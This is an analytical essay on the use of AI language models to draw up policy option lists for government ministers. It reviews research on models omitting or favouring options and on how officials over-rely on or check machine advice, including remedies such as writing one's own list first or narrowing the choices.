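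A system that recommends one option from a list may also misinterpret the list. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, ask what someone can infer about such a system from its recommendations alone. In their example, a person wants the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and gets one from a political science journal, because the AI used a broader definition of "economics" than she did.

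In this model, the adviser receives a menu of options, S, and replaces it with its own interpretation, I(S), which may omit some of those options and add others. The adviser then recommends the option in I(S) that ranks highest in its own fixed preference order. The person asking sees the menu and the recommendation but never the interpretation.

Kops and Tsakas impose one restriction, monotonicity. If every option on menu S is also on menu T, then everything in I(S) must also be in I(T). The adviser may misread both menus, but adding options to a menu cannot make it stop seeing something it saw before.

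This is enough for a test. Suppose the system recommends cameras when choosing between cameras and driver education, but recommends junction redesign when that is added to the menu. It must still have considered cameras, so it prefers junction redesign to cameras. Now suppose it recommends junction redesign over resurfacing, but recommends cameras when they are added to that menu. By the same reasoning, it prefers cameras to junction redesign. These preferences contradict each other, and no misreading of the permitted kind can explain the contradiction.

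The main theorem is that an adviser's recommendations fit some fixed order of preference combined with some monotonic misreading if and only if they never produce such a circle, of any length. If an observer finds no circle in a complete set of recommendations, misreading alone could account for every odd one. A circle means the adviser is inconsistent in a way that misreading can't explain, at least under this model.

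If the system recommends the lower speed limit from any menu, it must have considered the limit on every longer menu that contains all the same options. Suppose officials offer it the limit and driver education, and it picks the limit. If it then picks cameras from all five measures, it considered the limit and ranked it below cameras. If it never recommends the limit from any menu, officials cannot tell whether it ranks the limit low or does not consider it.

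A system could recommend what the minister wants every time and still not share her preferences, because several orders of preference can fit the same recommendations. To identify the adviser's preferences fully, Kops and Tsakas need a stricter condition, under which one interpreted menu contains another only when the original menus do. Even then, the adviser may have swapped the labels on the options and may recommend something that is not on the menu. Only a still stronger pattern rules this out. It is the usual economic test of a rational chooser, which requires that someone who has picked cameras over junctions never picks junctions when cameras are available.

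A ministry would struggle to run the full test, because five measures make 31 possible menus. Kops and Tsakas also assume that the adviser always gives the same answer to the same menu, and leave variable answers for later work, but chatbots often give different answers. The larger difficulty is that somebody has to write the menus, so if no official thinks of a lower speed limit, it will not be on any of them.

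### Human advisers leave things out too

Kops and Tsakas note that their results hold for any adviser who might misread the choice or want something different from the person asking. Civil servants and political advisers fit that description, so defenders of AI tools can fairly object that ministers never had complete and neutral lists of options.

Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, supports the objection with her experience of British government. At its best, she writes, a department researches a policy for months, tests it against the evidence and consults people who know the subject. At other times, a minister or special adviser arrives with a confident view that nobody present has the standing or the incentive to correct. More than once she watched "four blokes from the same school" settle a policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, to be announced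 in the morning.

Her main example is a reform of the probation service in England and Wales, which supervises offenders outside prison. In 2014 the justice ministry split the service and gave lower-risk cases to 21 companies, paying them partly according to whether offenders reoffended. The ministry ran no pilot, and probation staff objected. Data on reoffending take two years to arrive and do not show which company was responsible, so the ministry was paying for a result it could not properly measure. The number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million. Gilbert thinks anybody working in the field could have predicted the failure.

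Her other, much smaller case is the ministry's 2022 instruction to prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". Gilbert found no polling suggesting that the public had a view on the word, and she presumes that the decision-makers had not read sixty years of research on how labels affect offenders. She concedes that she found no study showing that the word itself reduces reoffending. A search tool could have shown the decision-makers the research on labels, and its limits, in minutes.

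The fair comparison is therefore with the lists ministers get now, some of which are very bad. Romer and Rosenthal acknowledge that a controlled agenda has the advantage of keeping the effort of deciding low and always producing a decision. Using a machine to draw up the list may still change the problem in a few ways.

The choice of options can steer a decision without anyone intending it. In the economic model, the proposer pushes spending to 80 because he wants 90 and knows what the minister will accept, but software can omit an option without having a goal or knowing anything about her. This is partly good news, because accidental omissions do not always favour the same side, whereas the proposer always goes as far as he can. But if a model consistently leans in one direction, its omissions could add up much as a proposer's would, and nobody could be accused of intending the result. People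 do still make choices earlier in the process. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among their four ways of analysing documents, and they treat the choice as a matter of governance that weighs speed and cost against depth and oversight.

The scale also differs, since the four men in Downing Street settled only one policy that night. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that officials across the British state now use models built mostly overseas to draft emails and summarise ministers' briefings, and that text from a language model has reached an act of parliament. Most of Dunn's interviewees were anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily check how widespread this is. If he is broadly right, one model's omissions may affect several departments.

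Suppose three departments consider the same problem, and each has a one in five chance of overlooking the best option. If their advisers work independently, all three will overlook it one time in 125. If all three rely on the same model and accept its list, they will overlook it one time in five. The true figures would lie between these two, since many real advisers went to the same universities and read the same newspapers, and officials using the same model will word their requests differently. But a finance ministry that checks the transport ministry's list by asking the same model is still getting a less independent second opinion than it thinks.

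Questioning an AI adviser also differs from questioning a human one. A committee could call the officials who overruled the probation staff in 2014 to explain their decision, but the reasons a chatbot gives for leaving out a speed limit may be as made-up as the weights it supplies after a ranking. However, officials can come close to repeating the original consultation with one line added to the papers, which is impossible with a civil servant. To do this, they must have kept the request, and the supplier must still run the same version of the model.

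## What language models favour and what they leave out

Officials who rerun a saved request may get a different answer, even from the same version of the model. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) describes a test in which three models repeatedly decided 500 legal disputes, each between two parties. The models gave inconsistent answers on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the disputes. All three were inconsistent on 24 of them, about twice as many as chance would produce, so some questions seem to produce inconsistent answers from every model. A list of policy options probably varies more than a choice between two parties because it can differ in many more ways, though its first option may stay the same while later ones change.

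One reply therefore can't show whether the lower speed limit is missing from the transport minister's list by bad luck or because the model hardly ever suggests it. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, developed a way to find out, using products such as cordless drills. They draw up the set of alternatives independently of the answers under test, because a set built from those answers would lack whatever the model never mentions. They then send the same request many times in fresh sessions. For each alternative they calculate the share of lists that include it, and its mean reciprocal rank:

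MRR = (1/n) × Σⱼ 1/rⱼ

Here n is the number of lists and rⱼ is the alternative's position in list j. A list that omits the alternative adds zero. Suppose the ministry runs its request ten times, and the lower limit comes first once, second once and fourth twice. It appears in 40% of the lists, and its mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4) / 10 = 0.2. A minister who sees only one of those lists has a 60% chance of not seeing the lower limit.

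Few if any researchers have published such a count for policy options. Most studies of policy give the model a fixed set of options to choose from, so they can show which options it favours but not which ones it would leave out. Much of the other evidence comes from consumer advice and opinion tasks.

### Would a second model help?

The test most like a ministry's short list concerns homelessness. In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave six models 160 scenarios set in Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana. Each scenario described a local dilemma and four possible policies, and the models had to pick one and rank all four. Pairs drawn from five of the models shared a first choice about 70–80% of the time, compared with 25% for two models picking at random. The sixth, a small model, agreed with the others less often.

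The models agreed less about the full order. Pairs of models scored between 0.31 and 0.65 on a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four policies make six pairs of policies, so on average two models put about four or five of those six pairs in the same order, compared with three by chance.

A ministry that consulted a second model would therefore often get the same first choice, but this wouldn't show that the choice was right. The models may agree because one policy is plainly better or because they share a leaning. Le Coz and colleagues also asked local experts to rank some of the policies, and their rankings differed from the models', but there were only two experts in each of three cities. GPT-4.1, one of the six models, had also written nearly all the scenarios and options, which the researchers and experts then reviewed. If GPT-4.1 left out a good policy,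 none of the six models was likely to have it as an option, and the test could not detect the omission.

A second opinion from an AI model may be more independent if the model comes from a different company than the first. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), eight models chose between directions for scientific research. By the study's measure, pairs of models agreed 61.9% of the time on average, and all three pairs in which both models came from the same company agreed more often than that. Choosing research directions is a different task from choosing policy, so the pattern may not hold for policy options.

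Some researchers argue that models give such similar answers to open-ended questions that they form an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that the original study used too easy a comparison. It compared answers to one question with answers to unrelated questions, and any set of answers to the same question looks uniform by that standard. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. Schaeffer and his colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. One of the main examples was a request for a metaphor about time, so the dispute is weak evidence of how varied a list of road-safety measures would be.

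### Familiar options and invisible ones

Models also tend to favour what is already popular, at least in matters of taste. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o repeatedly choose between two Facebook pages that a user already followed, for each of 1,000 users. Compared with random picks from the same pairs, GPT-4o favoured pages with more followers, though the effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Giving GPT-4o details about each user reduced the effect by more than half but narrowed the range of topics it chose.

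In the second study, 348 people picked films, books or podcasts from catalogues of 150. A model given no personal information chose items about 2.2 standard deviations more popular than those the people chose. A personalised model chose less popular items than the people did, but its choices were less varied than the generic model's. These results don't carry over directly to policy, since a policy may be popular because it works. But they suggest that telling a system about a ministry's past decisions could produce a list of options that looks well suited to that ministry but is still narrow.

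A Dutch test of voting advice comes closer to showing omission, because the testers knew which parties should have appeared. Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came top in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. According to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), the authority found that the chatbots directed right-wing voters towards the PVV and left-wing voters towards the alliance. The University of Amsterdam (2025) notes that several parties, including the Christian Democrats, hardly ever appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. The test covered parties rather than policies, but a model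 that reduces a dozen parties to the most prominent one on each side could narrow a policy debate in a similar way.

Language models also favour artificial intelligence in their advice. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 recent models for their top five investments, fields of study, careers and startup ideas. None of the 20 questions, each worded in five ways, mentioned AI. At least one AI-related item appeared in 75% of the lists, and when AI appeared it usually came first. Nearly every list about study and startups included AI, but only 41% of those about investment did.

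Nobody knows how often AI ought to appear on such lists, so Trabelsi and colleagues don't call this result a bias. They looked for bias by having the models estimate salaries from American job records. Jobs with AI-related titles paid 2.7% more than closely matched jobs, but changing only the title to an AI-related one raised the models' estimates by 10.2%. The models also overestimated how many students had completed AI courses, relative to similar computing courses.

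None of this was policy advice, but if the pattern carries over, it could affect two stages of the ministry's process. AI-controlled traffic signals might get on to the list more easily than a new speed limit sign, and then get too high a score for their expected benefits.

### Gaps in the training data

When a model leaves out a policy option, the cause may be its training text, its later tuning, or the official's request. The developer's staff chose the training text, so they had the first chance to prevent a gap in it. An official who bought the model for a country that the text barely covered had a later chance to catch the gap.

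A Romanian study provides some evidence of what thin coverage might do. Every bill in Romania comes with an official memorandum explaining the reasons for it. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models the text of 15 proposed laws and asked them to write the memorandum likely to accompany each one. They ran each request five times, producing 450 memoranda, and had another model score how close each one came to the original, from 1 to 5.

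Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6, while three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. All six did best on laws that followed a standard template, such as those implementing EU directives, where the average was 4.53. They did worse on laws with particular domestic motives, for which they tended to give plausible general reasons instead of the actual political ones. For example, a proposal to reserve money for one religious institution averaged 3.93.

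Lucau and Voicu conclude that ignorance of local context is a bigger risk to legislators than a stable political slant. It is reasonable to call such ignorance a risk, but they didn't measure slant in the memoranda, so they can't say which risk is bigger. They also didn't compare their results with those for a country that the training data cover well, and a bill with idiosyncratic motives might be hard to explain anywhere. The scoring model never gave a score below 3 and tended to reward longer answers. Matching the memorandum is also a limited test, because a memorandum defends a proposal, but a minister needs to know what else the sponsors could have proposed.

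*Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025), a Chinese study, compared social security recommendations from human researchers, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and the American model GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1's recommendations were more comprehensive and feasible than GPT-4o's and took better account of local conditions. The study suggests that regional training data may be the reason, but the models also differ in other ways, including how much reasoning they do before answering, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

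Some local knowledge may never have been written down. *Street-Level AI* (2025) reports that when models were asked to prioritise people for homelessness services, their rankings correlated little, or even negatively, with the official scoring system. The rankings also predicted poorly who received help, which the study attributes partly to caseworkers' unwritten expertise. These were decisions about individuals, but an AI-generated list of policy options could omit a county engineer's knowledge of a dangerous bend for the same reason.

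### Leanings that developers add or remove

A base model learns to continue text from the web and other sources. Developers then tune it on selected examples and ratings so that it follows instructions and answers appropriately. If this tuning makes the model avoid certain kinds of proposal, the people who chose the examples and ratings could have prevented it, but the official using the model could not see what they chose.

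Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, had models write thousands of policy recommendations for the United States, on subjects from immigration to Medicare. He used GPT-4o mini to label each one left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Every conversational model produced mostly left-leaning recommendations. The base models also leaned left, but generally less. Two models that he and others had tuned on partisan text leaned as intended, one left and one right.

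GPT-4o mini's labels depend on where that model places the political centre, which is a serious weakness in a test of whether such models are slanted. Rozado also made a comparison that doesn't depend on those labels, between the models' vocabulary and that of speeches in Congress. All the conversational models were closer to Democratic than to Republican language. He cautions that base models often write incoherently, which may hide some of their slant. The models he tested are now old, and his definitions of left and right are American.

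The comparison suggests that tuning can increase or reverse a slant, but the training text may also contribute. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined three families of models whose training text is open to inspection. The text used to train the base models contained 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned material as the tuning text. A developer tracing the source of a slant therefore has to check both sets of text.

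Politically slanted models can influence people's decisions. Fisher and colleagues, in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), had Americans talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral model without telling them it might be slanted. Participants gave their opinions on political topics in one task and, in the other, played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. People who had talked to a slanted model tended to move towards its position in both tasks, even when it conflicted with their own party's.

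The mayor's budget task is closer to a minister's decision than most tests of persuasion are. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the researchers had deliberately made the models partisan, so an ordinary model's milder slant could have a much smaller effect on an experienced minister. Participants could also see all four budget headings throughout, so the experiment shows that conversation can shift a choice among known options but doesn't test what happens when a slanted model leaves one out.

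Developers can also tune a model to be more consistent. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) rewarded a model for giving the same information when the same request was worded differently. Its recommendations about investments and jobs then varied less. This would make a list easier for a ministry to reproduce, but the model could still leave the speed limit out every time.

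### What the official asked for

The official who writes the request can cause an omission even if the developer has done nothing wrong. The official might explicitly rule out options that mean longer journeys, but vaguer instructions can also change the result.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested an instruction that sounds especially harmless, which was to consider people's long-term interests. They created 100 fictional American voters and had four models decide how each would vote on policy proposals. In one version the model simply predicted the person's vote. In the other it estimated how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no", and the vote went to the option with the higher total. One way of calculating the total was

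U(α) = Σₜ αᵗ × uₜ

where uₜ is the model's score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, numbered from 0 to 5. The weight α sets how much the future counts. Suppose the scores for "yes" are 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and those for "no" are 60 throughout. With α at 0.2, "no" wins by 75 to 53. With α at 1, every period counts equally and "yes" wins by 390 to 360. The researchers chose α, but the model supplied every estimate of the future.

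They also asked each model for its own view of each proposal, with no voter in mind. The table shows how often the votes matched that default view on issues where experts disagree, averaged over two ways of weighing the future.

| Model | Predicting the voter's choice | Serving long-term interests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
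| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%, in line with the models' default view. On subjects where experts largely agree, such as cutting carbon emissions, the same instruction moved votes towards the expert position. But the models' default views matched the experts on all those subjects, so a pull towards the default would explain both results.

The voters were fictional and the models are no longer current, but the subject was public policy, and a conscientious official might well write the same instruction. A model asked for road measures that serve the public's long-term interests has to assume what those interests are. On a contested question, it may use its own default assumption and present the result as a forecast.

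Models can also be very sensitive to how a request presents the options. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight models play a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player chose between baskets of prizes but had to spend points to see what was in them. In some rounds the game offered one basket as the default.

The default raised people's average earnings from 161 points to 175, and GPT-4o mini's from 143 to 180. GPT-4o mini and three other models all earned exactly the same average when there was a default, as would happen if they had accepted it every time. This didn't hurt their earnings, because the default was usually a good basket. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor showing them examples of human play removed the sensitivity.

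These were older models playing for points, so the size of the effect may not carry over to policy. But an official who writes "we are minded to install cameras, what are the alternatives?" has given the model a default, which may not be a good one.

Small details of a request matter in policy tasks too. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compared how models and people chose between pairs of Chilean policy proposals. The models matched people's choices 53–61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and their answers could change with the order of the proposals. An official who asks a model which measure the public would accept should expect little from the answer. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), a prompt written by subject experts consistently produced better recommendations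 to government agencies than the alternative prompt. The list of options therefore depends on the official's skill in writing the request as well as on the official's intentions.

Malthouse and colleagues found that brands missing from ordinary lists could reappear when the request included distinctive cues about them. A similar test could help explain why the model's list left out a lower speed limit. If the model describes lower limits well when an official asks about them directly, its training text probably covered them. If a neutral rewording then adds them to the list, the official's original wording is the most likely cause of the omission. If no reasonable wording does, the cause may be the tuning or a weak association in the training text. Finding out which would require comparing the model with its base version, which only the developer can do for most commercial models.

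## How officials respond to ranked and restricted options

If a model leaves out an option, such as a lower speed limit, it does little harm as long as an official notices and adds it. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied whether people notice such omissions, mostly in cockpits, hospitals and military exercises and seldom in ministries. Their experiments usually give people one piece of advice rather than a list like the one a minister gets. But the first measure on a ranked list works much like a recommendation, so the results give some idea of how an official might treat it.

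### Errors that a list does not reveal

People who rely too much on a machine make omission errors, such as overlooking the lower speed limit. They also make commission errors, in which they act on the machine's wrong advice. The transport minister would have made a commission error if the briefing had exaggerated how many deaths cameras prevent and she had relied on the exaggerated figure.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports a laboratory experiment in which volunteers flew a simulated aircraft and monitored its instruments. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and they did worse on the monitoring task than volunteers who had no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and they followed its recommendations even when accurate instruments showed that it was wrong.

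Those volunteers could have caught a missed event by looking at a gauge, but an official reading a list of options has no similar check. To confirm that these four measures are the only ones worth considering, he has to repeat the search he hoped the system would spare him, and nothing in the list prompts him to do that.

This difference in effort probably matters a lot. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests how far language models defer to security software, cites a review of computer advice in medicine which found that the effort of checking is one influence on how often people follow bad advice. It also cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it in other cases. Checking for a missing option is about as far from the easy case as possible, because even a long explanation of why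 cameras came first will not help anyone see which options were left out.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) similarly predicts that if a medical AI system given a particular task leaves out a finding, the doctor using it is unlikely to notice it on their own. The paper bases this prediction on earlier research into automation bias, and its own result is about the models rather than doctors.

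### Who follows the machine's advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc did not find the automation bias they expected in government. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* describes their three experiments in the Netherlands, in which people judged teachers. Each participant saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

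In the first experiment, 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. This is selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes.

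The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may behave differently from the public even without such a scandal, and one experiment conducted afterward can't separate the two explanations.

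The experiments on automation bias compared a machine with a human expert. People did not defer more to the machine, but they may still have deferred too much to both. On this evidence, a ministry that replaced an expert's list with a chatbot's would get about as much deference as before. Selective adherence could be a bigger problem for policy, because a minister who already dislikes lower speed limits has little reason to question a list that omits them. The experiments did not test this, since they concerned decisions about individual teachers and gave participants the contradicting evidence.

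People's experience with AI may also affect how they treat its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

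People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern by saying that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and more knowledge teaches them its limits. The advice was often right, so the figures measure how willing people were to follow it, not how often they made mistakes. Few respondents were at the expert end of the scale. The respondents also answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and an official with a moderate background today may know much more than one did then.

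Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They report that the cadets followed the AI's wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. Those percentages seem to be shares of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right. For rounds in which the advice was wrong, they estimate with a statistical model that the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the survey group about 18%.

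The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public. The public were therefore doing little better than guessing and had good reason to take advice. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the model adjusted for this difference in skill. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain it, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. One sign in favour of their view is that the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the public.

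Their finding that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI about 45% of the time is harder to accept. They conclude from it that people are more inclined to discount good advice than to accept bad. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580 rounds. The percentages are calculated from 1,592 rounds, so they appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the answer a person had already given, where keeping that answer did not mean rejecting advice.

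Some people distrust automated advice too much, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats as the opposite of automation bias. In a ministry, an official might reject a good measure because a chatbot suggested it. But the cadet study gives little idea how common this is. It also could not test omission errors, because respondents could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

### Writing a list first

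In both military surveys, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which may have reduced their reliance on it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting a machine's advice, including asking them to decide first. Overall, these methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the advice and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

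Ministry officials could write down every measure they can think of before opening the system's list. In the last section's example, only 40% of the lists the ministry received included a lower speed limit. Suppose 70% of officials would think of the limit unprompted, but only 20% would add it to a finished list that lacked it. The limit would then be missing in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of cases if officials read the system's list first, but in only 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% if they wrote their own lists first and then combined the two.

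The 70% and 20% figures are invented, and the benefit depends on the difference between them. Buçinca and her colleagues had people commit to an answer, which is easier than composing a list, so their experiment can't be used to estimate either figure. People probably think of fewer alternatives once they have seen a tidy list. A ministry could test this cheaply by giving two groups of officials the same problem and having one group write its own options before seeing the prepared list and the other group after.

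Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, point out a weakness in this kind of remedy. The machine still does its analysis separately, so the person has to interpret the output afterwards, when he is already anchored to his own first answer. This is a serious problem when only one answer is allowed. Two lists are easier to reconcile because the official can keep everything on both. He may still take the system's ranking as confirmation if it begins with the measure he wrote down first.

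A hurried official could also type "cameras, signs" and move on. This remedy works only for measures that somebody in the room knows about.

### Knowing that someone will ask

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later tested a different remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Volunteers on a simulated flight task who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, cites the experiment alongside Horowitz and Kahn's survey.

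Telling people that they were accountable worked less well with professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights, it made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, and for how they used the automation, were more likely to check it against other information and made fewer errors. This does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. The study does suggest that an announcement adds little for people who already know they must answer for mistakes, as ministers surely do.

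What officials expect to answer for may matter more. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychology of accountability in 1999 and found that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they can't guess and which is interested in how they decided. People tend to give the audience what it wants if they know what that is, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves.

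A transport minister who expects a committee to ask why she chose cameras can prepare a defence of cameras. Only a question about how she searched for alternatives, which falls under Bovens's accountability for procedure, would push her to look beyond the AI-generated list. Expecting questions could also make her follow the list more closely, if she decides that the top-ranked option is the easiest to defend. Judges in Kentucky may have made the same judgment when an algorithm advised them on bail.

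Officials need time to act on any of this. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, and a request from a minister's office often involves both. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, looks for the causes of automation bias in organisations as well as in users and technical design. A department that buys a system to halve the time officials spend on submissions is in effect telling them to limit their checking. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about armies. If an army's standing procedures direct soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation, even though soldiers make them.

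### Evidence without a recommendation

A system can also present the evidence for and against each option without recommending one, an approach researchers call evaluative AI. The transport minister would then see four measures in no particular order, each with the best case for and against it, and would decide among them.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared the two approaches by giving 290 participants word puzzles in which they judged whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some participants had no help. Others received a recommendation from GPT-4, alone or with additional material, and one group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty without a recommendation. The researchers selected the AI's outputs so that 70% were correct.

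Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Benk and Miller therefore looked at which mistakes people made, using two measures from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people can tell cases apart from how readily they say yes:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of false themes that she accepts, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means she is better at telling real themes from false ones, and a lower c means she needs less evidence to accept a theme.

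Two officials can be equally accurate but differ in how readily they approve measures. In a hypothetical example, two officials assess road measures, half of which work. The first approves 70% of the measures that work and 10% of those that don't. The second approves 90% and 30%, so lets through three times as many measures that don't work. Both are right 80% of the time and have a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8, but the response criterion (c) is 0.38 for the first and −0.38 for the second.

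In the experiment, a recommendation alone lowered c, the threshold for saying yes, by 0.19 compared with having no help, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling true themes from false ones, but their c was no different. All the participants were members of the public solving puzzles, so this is weak evidence about professional experts.

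If officials react in the same way, ranking cameras first and explaining why could lead them to accept cameras on weaker evidence than they would otherwise want. Removing the ranking would slow them down, since participants given only evidence took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given only a recommendation. The former special adviser who wanted the answer without opening the source would not welcome the change.

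Presenting evidence for and against each measure also does not restore a measure that was left out. Holmberg and colleagues observe that in evaluative AI people typically take no part in producing the evidence, so they weigh whatever possibilities the system presents. They also describe the Reflection Machine, a tool that asks users questions about their own reasoning. Such a tool could ask officials which measures they had expected to find and did not. Answering would take a minute, and of the designs they discuss, this one seems the most likely to bring a lower speed limit back into consideration.

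### Systems that remove options

Some systems go beyond ranking options and prevent people from choosing certain ones. A reasonable argument for this is that people are poor at judging when to trust a machine, so a designer may do better to have the machine remove the worst options and let people choose among the rest.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, built a system on this principle. An AI agent scores every possible action, and the system rescales the scores so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. It then keeps an action a if

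q(a) ≥ 1 − ε

where q(a) is the rescaled score and ε is a margin between 0 and 1. With a margin of 0 only the best action survives and the person has no choice. With a margin of 1 the person can take any action. (The full rule also adds a very small random amount to every score except the best, which makes it easier to search for a good margin.)

Researchers tested a system that limits people's choices on 1,600 players of a game about a forest fire. The forest was a grid of 100 squares, and at each step the player chose a burning square to put out before the fire spread. The system faded the squares it had ruled out, and players could not select them. The researchers varied the margin between rounds and found that a fairly narrow one, around 0.1, worked best.

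With the best margin, players scored about 30% better than players without support, on a measure that subtracted a point for every square that caught fire. The AI playing alone easily beat unsupported players, but supported players did 2.3% better than the AI, so people's own choices helped once the system had removed their worst moves. Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy and say that tests on real tasks are needed.

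Average accuracy can improve while some decisions get worse. Suppose an official makes 100 decisions, each with a known right answer. She gets 60 right alone and 75 right with a system that restricts her options, but five of the 60 she got right alone are now wrong.

| | Right with the system | Wrong with the system | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right alone | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Wrong alone | 20 | 20 | 40 |
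| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls those five cases counterfactual harm, meaning that the person would have got the decision right alone but got it wrong with the system. The rate of harm here is 5 in 100, which the net gain of 15 does not show.

Nobody can observe both columns of the table for the same decision, because the official makes it only once. The 2024 paper avoids this problem by assuming that removing wrong options never causes someone to miss a right answer that is still available. Under that assumption, the system causes harm only when it removes the right answer and the person would have chosen correctly without it. Researchers can then estimate the rate of harm before anyone uses the system, from decisions that people made without it.

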